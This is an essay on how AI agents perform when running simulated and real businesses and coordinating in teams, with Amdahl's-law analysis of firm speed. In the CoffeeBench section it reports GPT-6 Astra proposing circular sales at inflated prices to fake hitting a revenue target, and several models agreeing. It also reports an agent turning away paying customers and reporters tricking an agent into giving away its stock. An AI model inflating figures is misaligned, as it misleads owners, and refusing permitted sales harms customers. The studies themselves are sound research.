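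The stronger models were better at finding out what they couldn't see directly. Random guessing would have put 20% of the advertising money for each customer group into its most effective channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than this, and three of the weakest models did worse. Those two stronger models also predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately and wrote more contingency plans. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular groups of customers, which competitors were slower to copy. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, spent 11%. Because a more capable model probably does most things better, it is hard to tell which of these habits made the money.

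Slowness couldn't have hurt any of the models, because the simulated clock stopped while they worked and they could take unlimited actions each week. But when Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside two popular coding programs, the models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect this was because those programs' instructions are meant for software engineering.

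### Coffee and vending machines

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulation in which time is limited. Six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, and the model being tested runs one of the roasters. Each command takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400, compared with $3,200 for a rule-based program. Three of the eight models earned less than the program. GPT-6 Astra had higher revenue, at $45,800 against $35,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 bought its beans far more cheaply and kept 52% of its revenue after paying for the goods it sold, while GPT-6 Astra kept 40%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept only 8% and made a small loss.

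Good prices therefore explain much of the leaders' success. The simulation can't show what a faster agent would gain, because every command takes the same time for every agent. If two firms act in the same minute, the computer puts their actions in random order.

Sugiura and colleagues also gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both would appear to hit it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, but several other models often agreed. An owner who judged these firms by revenue would have thought they were growing, even though customers were getting no more coffee than before.

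Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses, has a longer test of a simpler business, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's page on the test repeats Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000 a year, so the best model reached about a quarter of that.

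According to Andon Labs, the best models kept working at a steady rate all year and got good wholesale prices by negotiating or finding better suppliers. Answering a supplier within a second would have gained them little, because new email arrives only overnight. The balances may be misleading, according to Chen and colleagues, because the language model that plays the supplier in Vending-Bench may reward promises that a real wholesaler wouldn't believe.

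### Fifteen new businesses in 77 hours

Real customers are harder to get. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, email and a website, and ran for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. The agents couldn't approach strangers directly, and they had to deliver, within 24 hours, something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

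| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. A business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra concluded that doing nothing was most profitable, and Andon thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

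Claude Fable 5.2 found customers but paid too much for them. Its business selling same-day funeral programs had the highest revenue in the trial, $338 from two sales, and the largest loss. It must have spent about $840. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Even a normal conversion rate wouldn't quite have made its businesses profitable. With the same clicks and the same average order, a rate of 4% would have raised their combined revenue from $698 to about $1,640, but they spent roughly $1,710. They would also have needed cheaper advertising, higher prices or customers who came back. (None of these figures include the cost of running the models, which Andon didn't publish.)

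The agents quickly set up their businesses, with websites and advertisements running within three days. Besides the funeral programs, Claude Fable 5.2 started a business called Translated by Tomorrow, which used speed as a selling point and made one sale. Fast delivery is useful to people who need a translation by the next day, but only if they can find the business.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors, earned nothing from customers and were mostly inactive.

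These trials are a harsh test. Three days is too short to build a reputation or win repeat customers, and $1,000 doesn't buy much advertising. Five businesses per model is also a small sample, and the weeks before Christmas may not be typical. Many people would also lose money if they had to start a business from scratch and show a profit within 77 hours, so the results can't show whether AI agents are worse than human founders.

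### A shop with customers on the doorstep

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) avoids some of these problems because the agent ran a shop for office workers for months. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the restocking.

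The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which sold online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. After a customer pointed this out, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

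The agent had answered customers quickly, sometimes making mistakes because it hadn't done any research first. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers then tended to face higher prices and longer waits, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

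Anthropic counts these checks among its most effective changes. It changed several other things at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the checks alone produced. But the shop's results did improve while its promised delivery times got longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if slowness had been holding it back. (Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which didn't help much.)

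*Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon, reports that the best models could run office vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025. They still depended on people to stock the machines and settle their disputes with customers. They were also easy to trick. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

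### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon put agents in charge of two larger businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, when a Slashdot headline about the store included the words "No Customers". According to technews, both businesses have high rents and human staff to pay.

The café started well, with revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The agent, called Mona, sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it. If the revenue includes both deals, they account for more than a quarter of it, and a café can't count on such deals every two weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, most days brought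 in fewer than ten purchases. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

Andon also changed the model behind the café. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* mentions that a Gemini model lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it. The café's results therefore come from more than one model. Part of the fall in sales may also be due to curiosity wearing off.

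Some of Mona's mistakes did involve time. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. But a faster model would probably have missed the same deadlines, because Mona could already write an order in seconds and didn't do it on the right day. It also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Frequent small orders reduced costs in Cachon and Fisher's inventory model, but only because processing them was cheap.

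Other mistakes came from poor information integration. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. The San Francisco agent, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written and needed a reminder. In both cases, a person or file in the business already had the relevant fact. A single AI system in charge of a firm won't necessarily use all the firm's information, because it still has to look up the right fact when it makes a decision.

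### Good work for somebody else's customers

AI agents do much better when a customer has already told them what to make. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best agent had scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.

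The same model lost money in all five of its MMM-Bench businesses. A freelance client has already decided what to buy and is ready to pay, whereas a founder has to find out what people want and persuade them to buy it from a company they have never heard of. The difference in results fits the idea that agents are held back more by poor market judgment and a lack of access to customers than by an inability to do the work. But an excellent human freelancer could also lose money in the first three days of a new business, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

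Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the group's standard for its own employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Faster models would produce the same first attempt sooner, but further attempts would take more time.

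### When the customers are AI agents too

Speed could matter much more if customers leave their shopping to AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about their menus and prices, receives proposals and pays for one.

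Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favored the first proposal it received. They estimate that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. For example, if three equally good restaurants make offers and the buyer is ten times as likely to choose the first as either of the others, the first gets 83% of the orders instead of a third. If the buyer is 30 times as likely to choose it, the first gets 94%.

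This rewards the restaurant that replies first, much as high-frequency trading rewards the fastest trader, and the customer may get a worse meal because a better restaurant replied a second later. The customer's agent could remove most of the advantage of speed by waiting a minute and then comparing all the offers, as frequent auctions would on a stock exchange.

Later evidence suggests that capable models are less swayed by the order of options when they can see all of them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose between hotels in New York, using 3,600 tasks based on 179 real properties. Each model saw every task twice, with the options swapped the second time. A model unaffected by order would pick the first-listed option half the time.

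Five of the 28 models, all small or weak ones with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel between 88% and 100% of the time. The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels themselves, although some still favored one position, and the most biased of them chose the first-listed hotel about 81% of the time. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A hotel might therefore gain more from knowing which model its customers use, and whether that model favors low prices or good reviews, than from being listed first.

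Kireyev's test doesn't fully answer the question about speed, however, because all the options arrive together. In the simulated market, an agent could accept the first proposal before the others arrived, and a model that compares a complete list fairly might still do that. To find out, researchers would need to send capable models the same offers with different delays and measure how often they wait for the slower ones.

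## Do teams of AI agents avoid coordination costs?

Teams of AI agents avoid some of the costs of human organization, but the agents still have to read and check each other's work and pass on the right facts.

Teams of AI agents save on coordination because agents read quickly and can be copied. A person may need an hour to read a long report and months to learn a job, while an AI agent can read the report in seconds and a firm can copy an agent that is already trained. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that developers could in principle design agents that never shirk, so nobody would need to monitor their effort. But they warn that developers can't be sure what goals an agent has learned, so conflicts of interest may remain.

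Other coordination costs come from the work itself. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the material is longer than that, agents have to summarize it for each other, and summaries leave things out. Some steps can't start until others have finished, however fast the agents are. If one agent's mistake could ruin the result, another has to spend time checking for it.

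### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams did some of both. Teams and single agents had the same average reasoning budget, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

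| Task | Tasks completed by one agent | By the best kind of team | By the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding facts in web documents | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can study the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. By contrast, crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. A centralized team used its budget on messages instead of the task. It gave the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

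Across all six tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Centralized teams also took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the effect of adding agents to tasks that single agents find easier did not pass their strictest statistical test. The result that passed was only that teams also do better on these tasks than on harder ones.

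They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, but these numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused rather than how often teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. It makes sense that centralized teams did better than independent ones, because a coordinator can catch a mistake that an independent team would copy straight into its answer.

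The comparison between single agents and teams depends partly on how researchers define an equal budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched budgets on average but didn't describe enforcing a limit in each run. In the paper's own pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalize teams for reading the same instructions several times.

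### The cost of reading each other's work

Debate gets expensive quickly as a team grows. Suppose K agents answer a question, and in each later round every agent reads all the others' latest answers and writes a new one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows that T rounds use as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers from a single agent. Here r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the agent writes, as opposed to reads. If r is 0.5, two rounds with five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers. With 50 agents, they cost as much as 1,325.

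A fair test of debate has to compare it with a majority vote over several answers from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed results from Choi and colleagues in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the same five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across the studies that made such comparisons, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower than repeated sampling or other baselines with matched budgets.

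Messages between agents can add information about the answer only if the agents have seen different evidence, though writing them may help a model think even when the evidence is the same. The agents also have to use what the others tell them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among copies of an open-weight model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four options.

### Teams of up to 1,024 agents

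The most successful recent teams limit how much each agent reads. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents post their findings as messages in a shared database. Each search returns only a few messages and ranks those cited by other agents higher, much as a web search engine favors pages that many others link to. An agent therefore reads no more per search in a team of 100 than in a team of two.

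In one test, agents looked for contradictions that researchers had planted in software manuals. A single copy of Claude Sonnet 5 found 10.6% of them, and a team of eight found 57.5%. With a much smaller model and an easier version of the test, the score kept rising up to 128 agents, reaching 50.9%. Teams that debated or shared one long document never scored above 7%.

These larger teams also used more computing power. But Qi and colleagues compared teams with similar budgets on the same web-document benchmark that Kim and colleagues used. At about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents with the database got 79.8% right, compared with 72.0% for four agents that couldn't communicate. So the small benefit that Kim and colleagues found on this benchmark was probably due at least partly to how their teams communicated. However, Qi and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the whole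 team's budget, so their results don't show whether it would have done as well.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 with no central coordinator. The agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without seeing its source code.

| Agents | Share of pandoc tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
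| 1,024 | 55.1% |

Kim and colleagues expected teams of more than three or four agents to hit a hard limit, because a fixed budget would leave each agent too little for reasoning. Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same amount of time, but larger teams had larger budgets. Judging by when the agents started, the largest team used roughly 4,800 agent-hours, compared with 6 for the single agent. Expanding from 128 agents to 1,024 took about seven times as many agent-hours and raised the score by only 4 percentage points.

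The time saved may be worth the cost to a firm that needs results quickly. The 128-agent team passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while the single agent hadn't reached that level after two hours.

The agents also had to coordinate, and they developed some familiar office procedures. Some specialized in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work would contact several of these specialists, hand the code to the first to reply and cancel its other requests. The researchers told the teams not to start new features in the last 45 minutes, so an eighth of the time went mainly to merging and checking existing work.

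In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 looked for ways to make a fragile quantum state more stable. From one starting point, the best team increased the energy gap that protects the state 10.8-fold, while six agents working alone increased it 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. The large gains required combining two kinds of change, and different agents had found the useful changes of each kind. Each team member used fewer tokens than an agent working alone, but the team had many more members, so this doesn't make the total budgets equal.

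Training can also make teams more useful. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) tested a model on difficult web searches with and without the option of delegating to other agents, on the same budget. Before training, the option lowered the model's accuracy from 59.0% to 58.0%. After the model was trained to delegate, the option raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. Results from models that never learned to work in teams may therefore underestimate what teams can do.

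More capable models don't always benefit from working in teams, though. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol designed eight power systems both alone and as a team. The team's designs cost the same for five systems and slightly more for the other three. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) found that a team followed clients' instructions as well as a single agent did, but its model fees were 2.64 times as high. An ordinary program with no language model, and therefore no model fees, did equally well.

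### How a team loses a fact

Suppose the umbrella chain uses four agents. A supplier emails the purchasing agent that 2,000 umbrellas will arrive on Thursday, but 600 have a faulty catch and must go back. The purchasing agent has been told to report quantities and dates, so it writes to the planning agent, "2,000 umbrellas arriving Thursday." The planning agent divides all 2,000 among the branches. A checking agent finds that the numbers in the plan match the summary and approves the plan. The shipping agent sends out the umbrellas, and 600 customers get a faulty one.

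Each agent acted sensibly on what it had read, and the process may have taken ten seconds. Faster agents would only have sent out the faulty umbrellas sooner. A second checker wouldn't have helped either, unless it read the original email. Checking against the originals is safer, but if every agent does it, the team loses much of the benefit of dividing the reading. Qi and colleagues' database offers a compromise by linking each message to whatever it relies on. The planning agent could have followed a link to the email, but it would have needed some reason to look.

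The risk of losing an important fact grows with the number of handoffs. If each handoff preserves the fact 95% of the time, it has a 77% chance of surviving five handoffs and a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

A single agent avoids handoffs, but it might overlook a relevant email after reading hundreds of others. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this choice. Dividing the work improves accuracy when agents gain more from a shorter, fresher context than they lose in handoffs. On a ledger-keeping test, the model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents failed to use an earlier fact in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a central coordinator.

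### A few giants or many specialists?

If coordination gets easier, firms might become larger or smaller. Hadfield and Koh argue that easier coordination could let a few firms operate across many industries. People can't easily pass on everything they know, which limits how many different businesses a firm can run well. AI agents might share skills across a firm, and what they learn in one industry might help in another. Amazon's sales forecasts improved less and less with extra data, but Hadfield and Koh think agents that learn from their own work could keep improving for longer.

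They have no formula of their own, but they cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split up. In the model, when organizing different capabilities becomes cheap enough and different markets need similar ones, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few very large ones. A simplified example shows why the change could be sudden. If combining any two businesses saves £1 million a year but costs £1.1 million to coordinate, no firms merge. If AI cuts the coordination cost to £0.9 million, a fall of less than a fifth, every pair has a reason to merge.

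Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that in many industries small specialists will gain instead. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses that use AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They expect specialists to connect through shared protocols, which are standard rules for exchanging requests and results. Linking 100 suppliers directly to each other means maintaining 4,950 connections, but with a common protocol each supplier needs only one, or 100 in total.

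Somebody still has to check the results. In their model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's own work, and γ is below 1 if the firm can reuse the same tests. The second is the cost of checking that the suppliers' work fits together, where q is the share of suppliers whose work depends on each other's. The constants b and d scale the two costs. Suppose both are 1 and γ is 0.5. If q is 0, so that no supplier depends on another, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the total cost from 2 to 4. If q is 0.5, the total rises from 10 to 132. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their arrangement to fail where everything has to stay consistent, as in a bank's central ledger.

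The formula doesn't explain why the suppliers should be separate companies, since a large firm could use the same protocol between its own departments. Klein and Wieczorek explain this by the cost of keeping up with new knowledge. A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of following every change in the law over hundreds of clients, while a firm that does everything has to keep up in every field. They expect this to favor specialists in fast-changing fields such as law, medicine and software, and large firms in steadier ones such as logistics. They also expect a few very large companies to run the protocols, so their predictions for specialists and large firms overlap.

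The experiments support parts of both arguments. More than a thousand agents can work usefully on one project, as Hadfield and Koh's argument would require, but the gains shrink and the computing bill grows. The shared database shows that agents don't all need direct connections, which fits Klein and Wieczorek's case for protocols. The Minecraft results suggest that dividing tightly linked steps still creates coordination costs. But the agents all worked for the same owner, so the results don't show how well separate companies' agents would cooperate.

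In the umbrella example, a single owner can let the planning agent read the supplier's email, whereas a separate purchasing company might keep its correspondence private. This advantage matters less when the buyer can easily check the result, as with a translation, so specialists have a better chance of competing for such work.

It also matters how we measure a firm's size. Klein and Wieczorek mention WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and 450 million users in 2014, as an early example of how much a small team can do. But they note that Facebook bought it that year for $19 billion, so the example also shows a large firm absorbing a small one. AI could lead firms to employ fewer people but own more businesses.

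## If decisions became nearly instant, what would still hold the firm back?

A firm that made every decision instantly would still have to wait for goods to arrive, buildings to go up and customers to make up their minds. It would also have to wait for people to check its decisions, unless it chose to skip those checks, which might be a mistake.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. If a share f of the total time runs s times as fast, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

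1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three for research and planning, six for trials and one for the regulator's review. If AI did the research and planning instantly, f would be 30% and f / s would be zero. The process would run 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, and the drug would go on sale after seven years instead of ten. If AI could instantly do the work that now takes up 90% of the time, the process would run ten times as fast.

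| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once the AI is fast, the firm gains more from speeding up the other steps than from making the AI faster. If f is 90% and the AI is instant, halving the time spent on the remaining tenth would double the overall speed.

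Some of those steps are hard to shorten. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Concrete usually needs about four weeks to reach its design strength. Regulators may have to wait for public comments, and a company may refuse to change its accounting software until the financial year ends.

AI could still shorten some of these steps indirectly, for example by designing a trial that needs fewer patients or finding a supplier closer to the shop. The law also describes how long one product takes, not how many a firm can develop at the same time. If research cost almost nothing, the drug company could start developing ten drugs at once, provided it could pay for ten sets of trials and find enough patients.

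### More code than software

Software is a good place to test this, because AI has spread furthest there and the work doesn't involve building or transporting physical goods. In randomized trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that developers completed 26% more tasks when they had access to an early AI tool that suggested the next few lines of code.

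In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, ending with agents that work on their own.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
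|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for people's work on the later stages. If one stage gives code and human effort equal weight, its output is

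((code^−3 + effort^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

where 1 is the starting level of each. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because people still do the same amount of reviewing and testing.

A count of releases may understate the benefit, since each release could contain more improvements than before. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and found that customers' total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen, although there were more new apps. The share that failed to find even a modest audience increased. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them. Neither problem would go away if the developers worked faster. (The data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.)

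### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company as its developers started using AI, with records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its developers to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and by more as they used it more. But in early 2026 output also rose among developers who didn't use AI, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. AI therefore multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 (if it caused none of that general rise) and 2.09 (if it caused all of it).

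The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was largest in newer projects, at 44%. In projects the company started before 2022, it was 12% and not statistically significant.

Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers.

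| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality probably didn't collapse. But this measure misses many defects, including those nobody has found yet.

Careful review remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged changes that a person had commented on took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

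This case is unusually favorable because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. In a broader study, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These are managers' impressions from before the strongest agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about a firm run entirely by AI.

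### Where AI helps to build AI

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing the code. One complicated migration took a sixth of the time such work had taken a year earlier.

Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. This suggests that people still have to be available for most of the work. But the 88% isn't the slow share in Amdahl's law, because a person might spend two minutes on a change that used to take two days.

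In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI systems that help build their successors were a major factor in the lab's recent progress. This could be consistent with the report, because AI may be doing much of the work while the remaining steps keep the overall pace about the same, or its contribution may have grown since October. Google's parent company also planned to spend almost $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so more computing power could explain part of the progress.

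### Mistakes at speed

A bad decision rule costs a firm roughly the loss per minute times the number of minutes until somebody stops it. If a firm acts 100 times as fast but takes just as long to notice its mistakes, it may lose 100 times as much. Three well-known failures show how much detection time can vary.

| | Loss | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | Almost $1 trillion in share values, most of it recovered within the hour | About 13 minutes, until an automatic pause |
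| Knight Capital, August 1, 2012 | More than $460 million | About 45 minutes |
| Zillow's home-buying program, 2021 | $881 million for the year | Months |

The flash crash began when a mutual fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. American regulators later found that the program matched its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders bought the futures and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many firms' systems then stopped trading because prices looked wrong, leaving few buyers, and some shares briefly changed hands for a penny. The futures exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. (Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, so the program may not deserve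 all the blame.)

When Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new software, a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new software reused an old setting, and on the missed server that setting activated a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program kept sending orders because it couldn't detect that earlier ones had already been filled. Knight lost over $10 million a minute. Its staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

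The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it.

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses to renovate and resell, relying on its forecasts of prices several months ahead. It couldn't learn how wrong a forecast was until the house sold, and an AI system that made each offer in a millisecond would have had to wait just as long. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought about 9,700 houses and sold about 3,000, then cut the value of the houses on its books by $304 million and closed the program. Press reports suggested that managers had also raised the company's offers to win more houses, so the forecasts may not have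 been the only cause.

### Why copies make the same mistake

A hundred human buyers will misjudge demand in a hundred slightly different ways, and many of their errors will cancel out. A hundred copies of one AI model have learned the same things from the same data, so they tend to misread the same situation in the same way. If each buyer's error has variance v and the correlation between any two buyers' errors is c, the variance of their average error is

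v × (c + (1 − c) / n)

where n is the number of buyers. If v is 400, a typical error for one buyer is 20 umbrellas. With 100 buyers whose errors are unrelated, the typical error in the average falls to 2. With a correlation of 0.5, it is still about 14, and adding more copies hardly reduces it.

Copies can behave differently if they see different information, and human buyers who read the same newspaper also share some errors. Buying models from several companies may reduce shared errors less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, chance alone would produce 33%.

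Shared errors also make AI reviewers less useful. If an AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, one bad decision gets through for every 1,000 made. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the AI and misses 80% of the mistakes, eight get through.

### What an hour's review costs

People still reject a lot of AI work. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Weale, Yang and Biernat describe how Google's model worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up a large program. Google used two of its optimizations, which cut one kind of preparation time by about 40% in long sessions, but human reviewers rejected four others.

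The formula for stale information gives the squared error added by waiting for such a review. The table shows this increase for an hour's delay, as a share of the variance V, assuming fresh data.

| Correlation between conditions now and later | Loss from waiting an hour |
|---|---|
| 0.99 after a day | 0.08% |
| 0.9 after a day | 0.9% |
| 0.9 after an hour | 19% |
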